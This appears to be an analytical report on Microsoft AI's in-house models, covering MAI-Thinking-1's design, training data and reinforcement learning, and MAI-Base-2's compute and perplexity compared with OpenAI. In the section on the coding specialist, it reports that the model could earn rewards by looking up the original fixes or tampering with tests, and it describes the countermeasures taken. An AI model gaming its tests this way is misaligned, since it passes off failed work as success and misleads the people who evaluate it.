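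The following month Microsoft moved another research group, AI Frontiers, into Microsoft AI, and it went badly. The group had about 50 people and came from Microsoft Research, the company's older and more academic research arm. It had developed software for coordinating AI agents and new designs for language models. John Langford, one of its founders, soon left. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) writes that the former Inflection leaders of Microsoft AI believe in scaling and are "aggressively not research". He means that they try to improve models by making them bigger and refining the data, and show little interest in new designs. He adds that all the group's other founding leaders seem to have reached a similar conclusion.

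Langford had lost an organisation he helped build, and he admits that his own interests lie in research, but his description fits Suleyman's public statements. In the June speech, Suleyman called intelligence "a function of compute" and praised disciplined engineering. Nadella, however, had told employees in March that the team should also achieve the next research breakthroughs.

A laboratory that is behind can make a lot of progress by concentrating on scaling, because others have already shown which designs work. Langford accepts that larger models predict better and that the returns to scale are more predictable than the returns to research. But he points to experiments at the Chinese company ByteDance suggesting that a version of one of his group's designs might match an ordinary model of twice the size. If that is right, a developer that ignores such ideas pays about twice as much for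 the same capability. The problem would get worse if OpenAI paused, because Microsoft would then have to find more of the new ideas itself.

### Humanist superintelligence

Microsoft AI calls its goal "humanist superintelligence". In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) defines this as very advanced AI that will "always work for, in service of, people and humanity more generally". He describes AGI as AI that can match people at all tasks, and superintelligence as AI that can go far beyond them. The humanist kind would work on specific problems, mostly within a single field, with limited freedom to act on its own.

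Suleyman argues for these limits on safety grounds. Developers would have to keep a superintelligence secure and under control (containment) and make it care enough about people not to harm them (alignment). If it keeps improving itself, they would have to do both continually. Suleyman says nobody he has met has a reassuring explanation of how to do this. He expects a set of specialised systems to pose less severe problems than one general, highly autonomous system.

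Suleyman's main example is medicine. The New England Journal of Medicine publishes very difficult diagnostic cases to challenge its readers. Suleyman reports that Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, reached 85 percent on them, while human doctors managed about 20 percent at best and ordered many more expensive tests. The result is impressive, but it comes from published puzzles rather than patients in a clinic. It is also little evidence of Microsoft's ability to train a frontier model, because Suleyman describes MAI-DxO as an orchestrator, software that directs other models through the steps of a task.

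In June 2026 Microsoft also announced that it would develop a frontier model for health with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. The model will draw on the Mayo Clinic's clinical data, and the group will then use it in its hospitals. Microsoft has advantages in this work, which could be very valuable even if it never produces the most capable general model.

It is unclear how firmly the humanist idea restricts what Microsoft builds. When Suleyman introduced it, he also told Axios that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help improve themselves, and that Microsoft was pursuing this and should. This is hard to reconcile with strict limits on autonomy, and Suleyman acknowledged that the balance was difficult to manage. He described himself and his colleagues as "accelerationists" who want technology to advance as fast as possible under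 some constraints. Microsoft also hasn't limited itself to specialised systems, since Farhadi's team builds general models.

### Self-sufficiency, or cheaper models

The team's other stated goal is independence. Suleyman told Business Insider that Microsoft needs to be "self-sufficient in AI", and that for this it must train state-of-the-art models with its own data and computers. He was open to using other companies' models too, and said there was no reason to be "religious" about where models came from. In June 2026 he told The Verge, in remarks that Gizmodo quotes, that the October agreement let Microsoft pursue superintelligence while it kept "buying and licensing" OpenAI's models. Self-sufficiency in this sense means being able to do without OpenAI if necessary.

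In November 2025, Suleyman expected the team to need "a good year or two" before it produced frontier models, and said it would be several years before Microsoft was fully on the path to self-sufficiency. In March 2026, he wrote that Microsoft now had everything it needed to build state-of-the-art models because it had settled its long-term plan for computing power. Soon afterwards, the Times of India reported him as saying that Microsoft still lacked the necessary computing power and would reach the state of the art over the next few years. Both statements could be true if Microsoft had settled its plan but did not yet have the chips.

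A sceptic might say that Microsoft mostly wants cheaper models and a stronger position with its suppliers. Goldman and Kahn call the industry's talk of superintelligence better marketing than science. In their March memos, Nadella and Suleyman both listed lower "COGS" among the reasons for the team's work. COGS is the cost of goods sold, which for AI products includes the chips that run the models. Suleyman (2026), in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*, reports that new MAI models in many cases cut the cost of graphics chips in Microsoft's products by 50 to 90 percent. One of them handles up to 90 percent of the tasks in a Microsoft security system, and larger models, in this case OpenAI's GPT-5.4, handle the hardest tenth. This saves money because another company has already built the more capable model.

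The bargaining argument is weaker for OpenAI because Microsoft pays no royalties for OpenAI's models. An in-house model could help Microsoft more in negotiations with Anthropic, or with OpenAI over what happens after 2032.

Suleyman responds to the charge of cost-cutting by saying that the benefit is "not only cost. It's resilience." He writes that every business must now assume that any model it depends on could disappear because of a security incident, a disagreement over business or policy, or a geopolitical shift. Microsoft therefore designs its products so that it can replace one model with another, as it would need to do if OpenAI withdrew a model. But the replacement would only have to be good enough to keep the product working, and it could come from Anthropic as easily as from Microsoft.

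The way Microsoft trains its models is better evidence that it wants more than savings. It could probably have got small, cheap models sooner by distilling OpenAI's, if its licence allows that. Instead it trained its own from scratch, which is slower and more expensive, and hired people who know how to do it. This makes sense for a company that expects to need its own models one day, though it also gives Microsoft the clean data that its business customers want. The models it had released by July 2026 were mostly small and cheap to run, which fits either motive. A very large base model would be much harder to explain as a way to save money.

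## How Microsoft trained its first reasoning model from scratch

In August 2025 Microsoft AI released MAI-1-preview, the first large language model it had trained entirely in-house, for public testing. The team trained it on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, when the contract with OpenAI still capped the size of Microsoft's models.

Microsoft's first in-house reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, followed on 2 June 2026. Its technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), is more than 100 pages long and covers the design, data, training runs and several things that went wrong. Nearly all the public information about the training comes from Microsoft, but the report is detailed enough that other laboratories could test many of its methods, which makes it easier to trust.

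### The design of the base model

MAI-Thinking-1 is built on a base model called MAI-Base-1, which has about a trillion parameters, or adjustable numbers, but uses only about 35 billion of them to process each token. An ordinary, or dense, network uses every parameter for every token. MAI-Base-1 is a mixture of experts: half its layers contain 512 small networks, called experts, and a router chooses 8 of them for each token. Training determines what each expert handles, so the experts need not correspond to subjects such as law or chemistry.

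This lets the model have many more parameters than it uses for each token. Each token takes about as much arithmetic as it would in a dense network of 35 billion parameters, although the whole model is almost 28 times that size. But the chips must still hold all the parameters in memory, and tokens must move between chips to reach their experts, which leaves expensive chips idle if the transfers are slow.

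Each of the network's 78 layers has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. The feed-forward parts alternate between a dense network and a set of experts. The attention parts repeat in groups of six, in which five use local attention, limited to roughly the last 512 tokens, and the sixth uses global attention, which covers all the earlier text. To fix a programmer's function, the model mostly needs the nearby lines, which local attention can process with little compute. If the function depends on another one 20,000 tokens earlier, the global layers can access it directly.

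Microsoft took most of these ideas from published work. For example, the pattern of local and global attention comes from Google's Gemma 3, and the method of compressing tokens before sending them to the experts comes from Nvidia. The team put much of its effort into finding out which ideas would still help in a very large model.

### Testing ideas on smaller models

A full training run costs too much to repeat for every idea, and a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. The team therefore tests changes on a scaling ladder, a series of models with the same proportions but different sizes. The smallest has 12 layers and 365 million active parameters, and the largest has 78 layers and 35.6 billion. Within a test, every model gets the same number of training tokens per active parameter.

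The team first fits a curve to the results of its current design:

L = A·C^(−α) + E

L is the model's average error on test texts that the team keeps out of the training data. C is the amount of computation, in FLOP, or the time that training takes. E is the error that would remain however large C became, since no model can predict text perfectly. A is the error above E when C equals one unit, and α determines how quickly that error shrinks as C grows.

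Suppose a new design reaches an error of L′ at a cost of C′. The team uses the curve to find what the current design would have to spend to reach the same error, and divides that by what the new design spent. The result is the efficiency gain, or EG:

EG = (A / (L′ − E))^(1/α) / C′

As an example with invented numbers, suppose A is 1, α is 0.1 and E is 0.5, and computation is measured in units of 10²⁰ FLOP. With 100 units, the current design reaches an error of 100^(−0.1) + 0.5, or about 1.131, and a new design reaches 1.115. The new error is only about 0.016 lower, but the current design would need (1 / 0.615)^10, or about 129 units, to match it. The efficiency gain is therefore about 1.29.

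The team used this measure to decide where to put the experts. The more common layout, with experts in every layer, was almost as efficient as the alternating layout when measured in FLOP, with an efficiency gain of 0.94. Measured in training time, it scored only 0.73, meaning that the alternating layout reached the same error in 73 percent of the time. The team also tried a version with experts in every layer and one expert that worked on every token. It slightly beat the alternating layout in FLOP, at 1.03, but still lost on time, at 0.82. These results partly reflect Microsoft's own chips and software and might not hold in another laboratory.

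Results from small models can still fail to hold in larger ones. For an earlier generation of models, the team compared two mixtures of training data, one with a lot of code and one with more science and mathematics. In small models, the science-heavy mixture gave better predictions of scientific text. The team then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, using about 20 trillion tokens. Midway through training, the code-heavy model overtook the other on science too.

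The team attributes this to two sources of good scientific text that contained many near-copies. These sources made up 11.8 percent of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3 percent of the other. A small model could keep learning from them, but a larger one soon ran out of new things to learn.

Those two runs together took about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. That is nearly as much compute as the pre-training of MAI-Base-1.

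The improvements added up over several generations. The first design that the team trained on Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would have needed 69 percent more computation to reach the same error as the last two generations. The team's experiments with designs partly answer Langford's complaint that Microsoft AI favours scaling over research, though many of its choices came from ideas that other laboratories had published.

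### The training data

Pre-training used 30 trillion tokens. Code made up 55 percent, most of it from public repositories on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. Science and engineering made up 16 percent, general web text 15 percent and mathematics 5 percent. The rest came from PDFs, books, journals and text in other languages. The team repeated scarce material and sampled from what was plentiful, using the mathematics more than five times on average but only about half of the available web text.

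Microsoft's crawler collected about 1.2 trillion web pages, most of which the team discarded while preparing the training data. Removing blocked sites, duplicates and near-duplicates left 190 billion pages, 73 billion of them in English. For the general web collection, the team then discarded the worst 70 percent of the English pages and filtered the rest again, which left about 4.6 billion.

The team used no text written by language models in pre-training, and it did not distil other companies' models at any stage. Microsoft AI accepts that distillation gives a model abilities faster, but argues that it makes the model harder to steer and to keep improving. According to its launch announcement, *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a distilled model remains tied to the design choices of the model it imitates. The team published no experiment comparing the two approaches, so it is hard to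 tell how large this disadvantage is.

The policy of training without distillation has a clear benefit if OpenAI pauses. Microsoft would eventually stop getting stronger models from OpenAI to distill, but a laboratory that can train a model without a teacher does not need them.

The separation from other models is probably not perfect. Microsoft ran a detector for AI-written text on the web pages in its training data, but it describes no such check for the GitHub code, which dates up to June 2025. By then many programmers were using assistants such as GitHub Copilot, so some code written by OpenAI's models was almost certainly included by accident. The team also used Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba to find similar documents and judge the quality of some pages, so those models influenced which text MAI-Base-1 was trained on, although they did not write it.

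Outsiders cannot fully check how clean the data is. Microsoft has not disclosed the full list of datasets or the companies that supplied them, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*.

### The pre-training run

The team trained MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 GB200 chips at one site, apparently Microsoft's data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. After pre-training, the team ran two stages of mid-training on another 3.55 trillion tokens, 90 percent of them code, science and mathematics. These stages increased the amount of text the model could handle at once from about 16,000 tokens to 64,000 and then 256,000. By the same rule of thumb as before, pre-training and mid-training together took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

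With thousands of chips, something is always failing. The team measures how much this slows a run using goodput, the time the run would take under ideal conditions divided by the time it actually takes. Pre-training reached 90 percent goodput and lost 51 hours, which implies that it lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks. The team did not have to skip any data or change the settings by hand during the run.

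The "ideal" speed is still far below the chips' theoretical maximum, and the run used only about 20 percent of the peak speed that Nvidia quotes. This is partly because the team accepted slower training in return for exact repeatability. Two runs with the same chips, software and settings produce identical models, down to the last bit. If a run goes differently from an earlier one, the engineers know that something has changed and can look for it.

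Microsoft then compared MAI-Base-1 with other companies' base models on four private collections of text, covering code, general questions, science and mathematics. MAI-Base-1 predicted all four better than DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Gemma 4 did. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 1.6 times as many parameters as MAI-Base-1, did better than it on all four. The collections came from the set of tests the team had used to choose MAI-Base-1's design and data, which probably gave it some advantage. The comparison covered only models with public weights, so it gives no direct evidence of how close Microsoft was to OpenAI.

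### Learning to reason without examples

A developer can teach a new model to reason by first training it on reasoning written by a stronger model. Microsoft had no earlier reasoning model and had ruled out copying anyone else's, so its model started reinforcement learning without such examples. The first prompt described, in plain text, an assistant that thinks about a question and then answers it.

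The team used a variant of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, typically 128, and a grader gives each one a reward. The method then calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 32 of the model's 128 repairs to the earlier function, which crashes on an empty list, pass all the tests. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each successful repair then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each failed one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the successful repairs more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

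If all 128 repairs had passed, the model would have had no differences between them to learn from. The team therefore had the model try each problem 16 times first, and dropped the problem if almost none of the attempts succeeded or more than 80 percent did. To save computing power, the team initially limited answers to 8,000 tokens, then doubled the limit in steps to 128,000 as the model improved.

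Microsoft AI gives examples of how the model's reasoning changed. In one competition problem, the model had to find the sum of three possible values of a number. A weaker version guessed two of the values from numbers in the question and answered 704. A stronger version worked out four candidates, checked each against the conditions, rejected 512 and added 8, 32 and 200 to get the correct answer, 240. The team chose these examples, but the rising benchmark scores during training also suggest that reinforcement learning improved the model.

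### Three specialists in one model

The team trained three specialist models in parallel, all with the same basic method but with different tasks and graders.

The STEM specialist covered science, mathematics and competitive programming. The team collected more than 5 million problems from textbooks, academic papers, competitions and other sources. It turned many multiple-choice questions and proofs into problems with an open answer, because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer and a proof is hard to grade automatically. It dropped problems whose reference answers looked wrong.

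The coding specialist learned to act as an agent, reading files, running commands and using the results to decide what to do next. Its tasks came largely from real repairs on GitHub. The team started with 102 million pull requests, which are proposals to change a program's code. About 4.87 million changed both code and tests and were linked to a description of the problem. An AI agent then tried to rebuild each program as it had been before the repair. The team kept the 265,617 tasks in which some tests failed before the repair and passed after it, and the results were consistent. It also generated more than 130,000 tasks in simulated business software, such as travel booking systems.

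The model could sometimes earn a reward by cheating. The original repairs were public, so it could look for them online or in the program's saved history, and it could also tamper with the tests. The team restricted internet access, deleted the later history, restored the test files before grading, and had another model look for suspicious behaviour. Microsoft AI admits that some forms of tampering are still hard to prevent.

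The specialist for helpfulness and safety needed a different kind of grader, since no test can determine whether an answer is clear or has the right tone. The team trained a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, and combined it with AI judges and simple automatic checks. Any unsafe answer got the lowest possible reward, however good it was otherwise. The reward model could not have enforced this rule alone. In one audit, it gave 88 percent of the answers that broke Microsoft's safety policy a score of at least 3 out of 5.

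The team merged the three specialists by training a single model to reproduce their good answers. Just over half of the examples came from STEM and competitive coding, but those examples made up 89 percent of the text because their reasoning was long. A short final round of reinforcement learning improved safety and style and reduced needless refusals.

This merging is a form of distillation in which the teachers were Microsoft's own models. That probably explains why the model's product page, *MAI-Thinking-1*, mentions fine-tuning on "model-generated completions" although Microsoft says it does not distil other companies' models.

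### Keeping long runs stable

Reinforcement learning can go well for hundreds of steps and then collapse within a few, as several of Microsoft's early runs did. This was a serious problem because a model that starts without examples of reasoning needs thousands of steps to learn to reason well.

One danger is that the model's answers become too similar, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen approaches that the model tries. But if the model chooses tokens too randomly, its answers turn into nonsense. Researchers measure this randomness as entropy, and the team set a target for it. GRPO already limits how much credit an update gets for making a token more likely. In Microsoft's version, the credit for a token in a good answer stopped growing once the token's probability reached 2.5 times its old value. When entropy fell below the target, the software gradually raised this limit,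 up to a maximum of 5, so that unlikely tokens could get more credit. When entropy was too high, it lowered the limit again.

GRPO leaves some updates unlimited by design, so that training can undo mistakes. For example, if a token in a bad answer has become more likely, an update of any size can lower its probability again. The team found that a few extreme cases could produce corrections large enough to ruin a training run, so it capped the ratio between a token's new and old probability at 50 in these calculations.

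Rounding errors also caused trouble, because the program that generates answers and the one that trains the model on them do arithmetic slightly differently. In a mixture of experts, a tiny difference can send a token to a different expert. These differences accumulate over an answer of 100,000 tokens, and the training program adjusts the model in response to changes in probability that come only from the arithmetic. The team made both programs use the same number format and recorded which experts the first program used so that the second could use the same ones.

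When a run collapsed anyway, going back to an earlier copy of the model often didn't help, because that copy already had the fault. The team instead trained the base model to reproduce about a million successful answers, mostly from the later part of the run, and then restarted reinforcement learning from the resulting model.

The same procedure let the team use answers from earlier runs to carry progress over to each new base model, instead of teaching it to reason from the beginning. This may be how the team finished MAI-Thinking-1 so quickly. The books and journals in the training data run to March 2026, so pre-training probably ended only about two months before the June launch.

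Most of the computing power for this training goes to writing answers. The largest reinforcement learning run used 4,864 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, with 4,096 generating the model's answers and the other 768 training the model on them.

### The results in June 2026

The table shows some of the results Microsoft AI published at launch. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. The two SWE-Bench tests require a model to repair real software, and Terminal-Bench tests it on varied command-line tasks. A dash means the report gives no score.

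| Benchmark (percent) | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | – | 80.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 52.8 | – | 53.4 | 57.7 | 55.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 67.9 |

These are strong results for a first reasoning model with 35 billion active parameters, but they were not at the frontier even then. In its launch announcement, Microsoft AI called the model "toe-to-toe" with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. That is fair, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 beat both models on that test, and Opus was well ahead on the other two software tests. The 97 percent on AIME 2025 is a poor measure of the remaining gap, because several of the best models were already close to a perfect score.

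The largest gap is on Terminal-Bench, where GPT-5.4 scored 29 points higher. Microsoft had not trained its model specifically for this kind of task, so more training might have closed part of the gap quickly. However, the team ignored the benchmark's time limits when it tested its own model. The other companies' scores in the table come from those companies' publications, which may have used different settings, so small differences mean little.

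Microsoft also paid professional raters to compare the model's answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6's on 1,276 tasks, without telling them which model wrote each answer. The raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 in 49 percent of cases and Sonnet in 45 percent, and rated the rest as ties. The average preference was 0.07 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, with a margin of error of 0.06. Microsoft's model did better on conciseness and style, and the two were about equal on accuracy, completeness and following instructions. Raters preferred Claude Opus 4.6 to MAI-Thinking-1 by 52 percent to 43 percent.

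This comparison used everyday requests in English, such as answering questions, brainstorming and writing. The raters did not test whether the models could complete long tasks with tools. The result suggests that MAI-Thinking-1 was a good assistant, but it is weak evidence about the abilities that matter most for continuing OpenAI's research.

The model handles only text, and it scored 60 percent on a test of finding and copying passages in very long documents, against 95 percent for the best models. The team did not run structured tests for dangerous capabilities before this release. Microsoft first offered the model to selected customers, then opened it to the public as a preview in August, according to Microsoft AI's updated announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*.

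### How much Microsoft still needed from OpenAI

MAI-Thinking-1 is good evidence that Microsoft can run the whole process without OpenAI's models, from collecting web pages to training a model that reasons. The team assembled its own data, built its own training software, called YOLO ("You Only Launch Once"), and its own reinforcement learning system, called Rocket, and trained the model in a Microsoft data centre. Microsoft still depends on Nvidia for training, but it has run the finished model on its own Maia 200 chips, which produced over 40 percent more text than Nvidia's GB200s for the same power.

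Microsoft did use a few things from OpenAI. It used OpenAI's published tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, because Microsoft's existing tools already worked with it. The team had seen somewhat better results from its own tokenizers, so it could replace OpenAI's in a future model. Microsoft also used GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 to grade answers on some benchmarks, which doesn't affect what the model learns.

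Microsoft AI does not name most of the models it used inside the training process. AI judges graded many of the answers in reinforcement learning, and other models rewrote problems, rated their difficulty and built the coding tasks. If some of these models were OpenAI's, they influenced what MAI-Thinking-1 learned, even though it never trained on their answers to the same problems. The companies might then disagree about whether MAI-Thinking-1 is free of OpenAI's IP. But Microsoft could use models with public weights, or MAI-Thinking-1 itself, for most of this work, so losing access to OpenAI's models would probably slow the process without stopping it.

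## How close Microsoft's newest base model comes to OpenAI's

Microsoft AI's *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI* (2026) announced on 15 October that Microsoft had finished pre-training MAI-Base-2, the successor to the base model behind MAI-Thinking-1. By the measure OpenAI uses to track its own base models, MAI-Base-2 comes close to the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model that the GPT-6 models have since succeeded. Because the measure covers only pre-training, it is good evidence of how strong a starting point Microsoft now has, but much weaker evidence of what Microsoft can build from it.

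### The size of the training run

MAI-Base-2 is a mixture of experts like its predecessor. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are used for each token, according to *微软AI负责人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a Business Insider story. Both figures are more than twice those of MAI-Base-1. Microsoft trained the model on 50 trillion tokens, 18 percent of them related to images. The image data should help Microsoft build a reasoning model that can read charts and screenshots, which MAI-Thinking-1 can't do because it handles only text. Pre-training took 38 days on 16,000 GB200 chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. Microsoft is already preparing MAI-Base-3.

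A model this large is probably not meant only to save money, since it does more than twice as much arithmetic per token as MAI-Thinking-1.

The amount of computation follows from the rule of thumb used earlier for MAI-Base-1:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When the network processes a token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the network to find out how to change the parameters. This takes about four more operations per parameter, two to calculate how the error depends on the parameter and two to calculate how it depends on the value the parameter multiplied. For MAI-Base-2, the rule gives 6 × 80 billion × 50 trillion, or about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

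The same rule gives about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for MAI-Base-1 with mid-training and about 6.4 × 10²⁴ without it. If the 50 trillion tokens cover pre-training alone, the new run was about 3.7 times as large as the old one.

The rule leaves out the compute used to compare each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. This probably adds a few percent in a network laid out like MAI-Base-1, where most attention layers cover only about 512 tokens. The rule also leaves out all compute used outside the final training run, which is a larger omission. Microsoft's data experiments for an earlier generation used a lot of compute, so developing MAI-Base-2 may well have taken far more than 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

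The estimate can be checked against the speed of the chips. Running 16,000 chips for 38 days comes to 14.6 million chip-hours, so if the estimate is right, each chip must have averaged about 460 trillion useful operations per second. In the MAI-Base-1 run, which used 8,192 chips for about 510 hours, each chip averaged 430 trillion. The two speeds should be similar, as they are, because the same laboratory used the same type of chip for both runs. They would probably not match so well if Microsoft had misstated the number of parameters, the number of tokens or the duration by a factor of two.

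### A quarter of OpenAI's compute

On the day of the announcement, Suleyman told a staff meeting that Microsoft's new base model was stronger than the one then behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the compute OpenAI had used. According to 凤凰网, he said Microsoft had privately compared the model with several of OpenAI's, including Spud, the one behind GPT-5.6, and that Microsoft's model did better on tests of how well a model understands and predicts patterns in information. He added that the comparison used technical information Microsoft holds about OpenAI's models.

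Taken literally, this means OpenAI spent about 10²⁶ FLOP on pre-training Spud. At the speed Microsoft achieved, that would take 64,000 GB200 chips 38 days. The estimate is rough. If "a quarter" meant anywhere from 20 to 30 percent, OpenAI's run took between 0.8 and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suleyman may also have counted stages of OpenAI's training that Microsoft had not yet reached, which would make Microsoft look more efficient than it is.

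Suleyman was praising his own team to its members, so he had an obvious reason to be generous. But Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI and sells OpenAI's models, so its executives also have some reason not to belittle them. He was also unusually well placed to know, because Microsoft's licence covers the architecture and weights of OpenAI's models. The number of active parameters can be worked out from these, and the only other figure needed to estimate the training compute is the number of training tokens.

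A fourfold saving is plausible, because Microsoft finished later than OpenAI and could use whatever the field had learned in the meantime. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from an AI company without access to the largest clusters, reports much larger savings. Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, for roughly $500,000. It then used ten times as much compute to train a model that beat every publicly available open base model on tests of prediction. If a small company can save this much, Suleyman's claim is easier to believe, but Microsoft's efficiency may not be much of an advantage for long.

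Suleyman also claimed that MAI-Base-2 requires a twelfth of the compute of a DeepSeek model, which he did not name. If he meant V4 Pro, he cannot have been comparing the compute the two companies actually used. Magic puts its own matching run at about half the compute of GPT-3, which would make DeepSeek's run about 25 times GPT-3's. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so DeepSeek's run would have taken about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the compute used for MAI-Base-2. Suleyman presumably meant that DeepSeek's methods would need twelve times as much compute to reach the same error as MAI-Base-2. Microsoft calculates such efficiency gains from a fitted curve, and here it would have to extend the curve far beyond the size of the model DeepSeek trained. His claim about OpenAI, as reported, was about compute that OpenAI had actually used.

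### What log-perplexity measures

Five weeks later, on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wants developers to use the measure for shared safety standards, including agreed limits on their models. The same day, Suleyman gave outsiders a figure to compare with OpenAI's. "MAI-2 Base", evidently the model announced in October, had scored 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation text. He called this "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*.

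Suppose the evaluation text contains the programmer's function for averaging a list, which ends with the line "return total / count". A tokenizer might split this line into four tokens. Suppose the model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.25, in order. The errors, again the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, are about 0.11, 1.20, 0.51 and 1.39. Their average, about 0.80, is the model's log-perplexity on the line.

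Perplexity is e raised to that average, here about 2.2. This means the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens. The average also corresponds to a typical token probability of e^(−0.80), or about 45 percent.

Faisal reports that OpenAI's curve starts at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and that its newest models score below 0.8. If OpenAI also uses natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token was about 37 percent for GPT-3.5, 40 percent for GPT-4 and 44 percent for MAI-Base-2. The steps look small because every good model already predicts the easy tokens, such as a closing bracket, so further gains have to come from harder ones. To raise the probability of "count" in the example, a model has to infer that the function calculates an average.

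Pachocki argues that this process produces most of the intelligence in modern AI and that other methods mostly harness it. His argument rests on the equivalence of prediction and compression. If a model gives a token probability p, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. With MAI-Base-2, a program could store OpenAI's evaluation text in about 9 percent fewer bits than with the base model of GPT-4o, which scores about 0.904. To save those bits, MAI-Base-2 must have found regularities in the code that the older model missed.

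The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's curve was almost flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, except for the larger GPT-4.5. The curve dropped quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. GPT-6.2 scores far better than GPT-5.2, and an unreleased OpenAI model scores even better.

On this measure, Microsoft has therefore passed the base models that OpenAI's products relied on until late 2025. It has also reached the steep part of the curve, where a small gap in score can mean being only a short time behind, but a developer that stops improving soon falls far behind.

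Some of the curve's shape may be misleading. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the blogger thezvi mentions a concern that the published scores do not correct for this. The researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Thezvi doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of text held out from training. These problems affect comparisons with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more than the comparison between MAI-Base-2 and OpenAI's recent models.

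### How Microsoft could take OpenAI's test

Most companies could not have produced a comparable number, because log-perplexity depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose another tokenizer splits "count" into two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.26 and the second 0.96. The product is about 0.25, so the model has predicted the word as well as before. The total error on the line is still about 3.2, but it is now averaged over five tokens instead of four, so the log-perplexity falls from 0.80 to 0.64.

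Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), so comparing the two companies' error per token would make Anthropic's models look much better than they are. Developers can avoid this by dividing the total error by the number of characters, but OpenAI publishes its figures per token.

Microsoft did not have this problem because Microsoft AI had built MAI-Base-1 with OpenAI's published tokenizer, o200k_base. That choice later made its base models directly comparable with OpenAI's.

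Microsoft also needed the evaluation text, which is private. OpenAI took it from its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Anthropic replied to Pachocki in December with a curve for its models, but had measured them on its own code. Outsiders can therefore compare only how fast the two companies' curves fall, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains.

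界面新闻's *微软AI首席执行官苏莱曼* (2026) reports that Suleyman released Microsoft's score with OpenAI's permission. He released it on the day Pachocki's essay appeared, which suggests that Microsoft had scored the model beforehand. The permission makes the figure more credible, because OpenAI knows how its own models score on the text and had little reason to approve a flattering comparison it knew to be wrong.

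Private code is a good test in one respect, because a model cannot have memorised it from the public web. But Microsoft has rights to some of OpenAI's code, so its model's score is comparable to OpenAI's only if Microsoft kept the evaluation text out of its training data. OpenAI's models may also have an advantage if OpenAI trained them on other code by the same engineers, in the same style. If Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 mostly on code, as it did MAI-Base-1, the score could overstate how well the model predicts a medical paper or a contract.

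The test might also affect whether MAI-Base-3 is subject to the compute thresholds for models built with OpenAI's intellectual property. Scoring a finished model on OpenAI's text does not change the model's weights, so scoring alone should not count as building the model with that property. If Microsoft used such scores to choose the data or design of MAI-Base-3, OpenAI would have a stronger case that the thresholds apply.

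### Ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, or level with it

In October Suleyman told staff that Microsoft's model was better than Spud, but in November he told the public that it was in the same ballpark. The difference could come from the tests, since Microsoft may have relied partly on its own collections of text in October, and a laboratory tends to do well on texts it has used to guide its choices. He may also have been more polite in November because he needed OpenAI's consent for the post. But he would have had good reason to mention it if MAI-Base-2 had beaten Spud on OpenAI's own code, so it most likely came slightly behind on that text.

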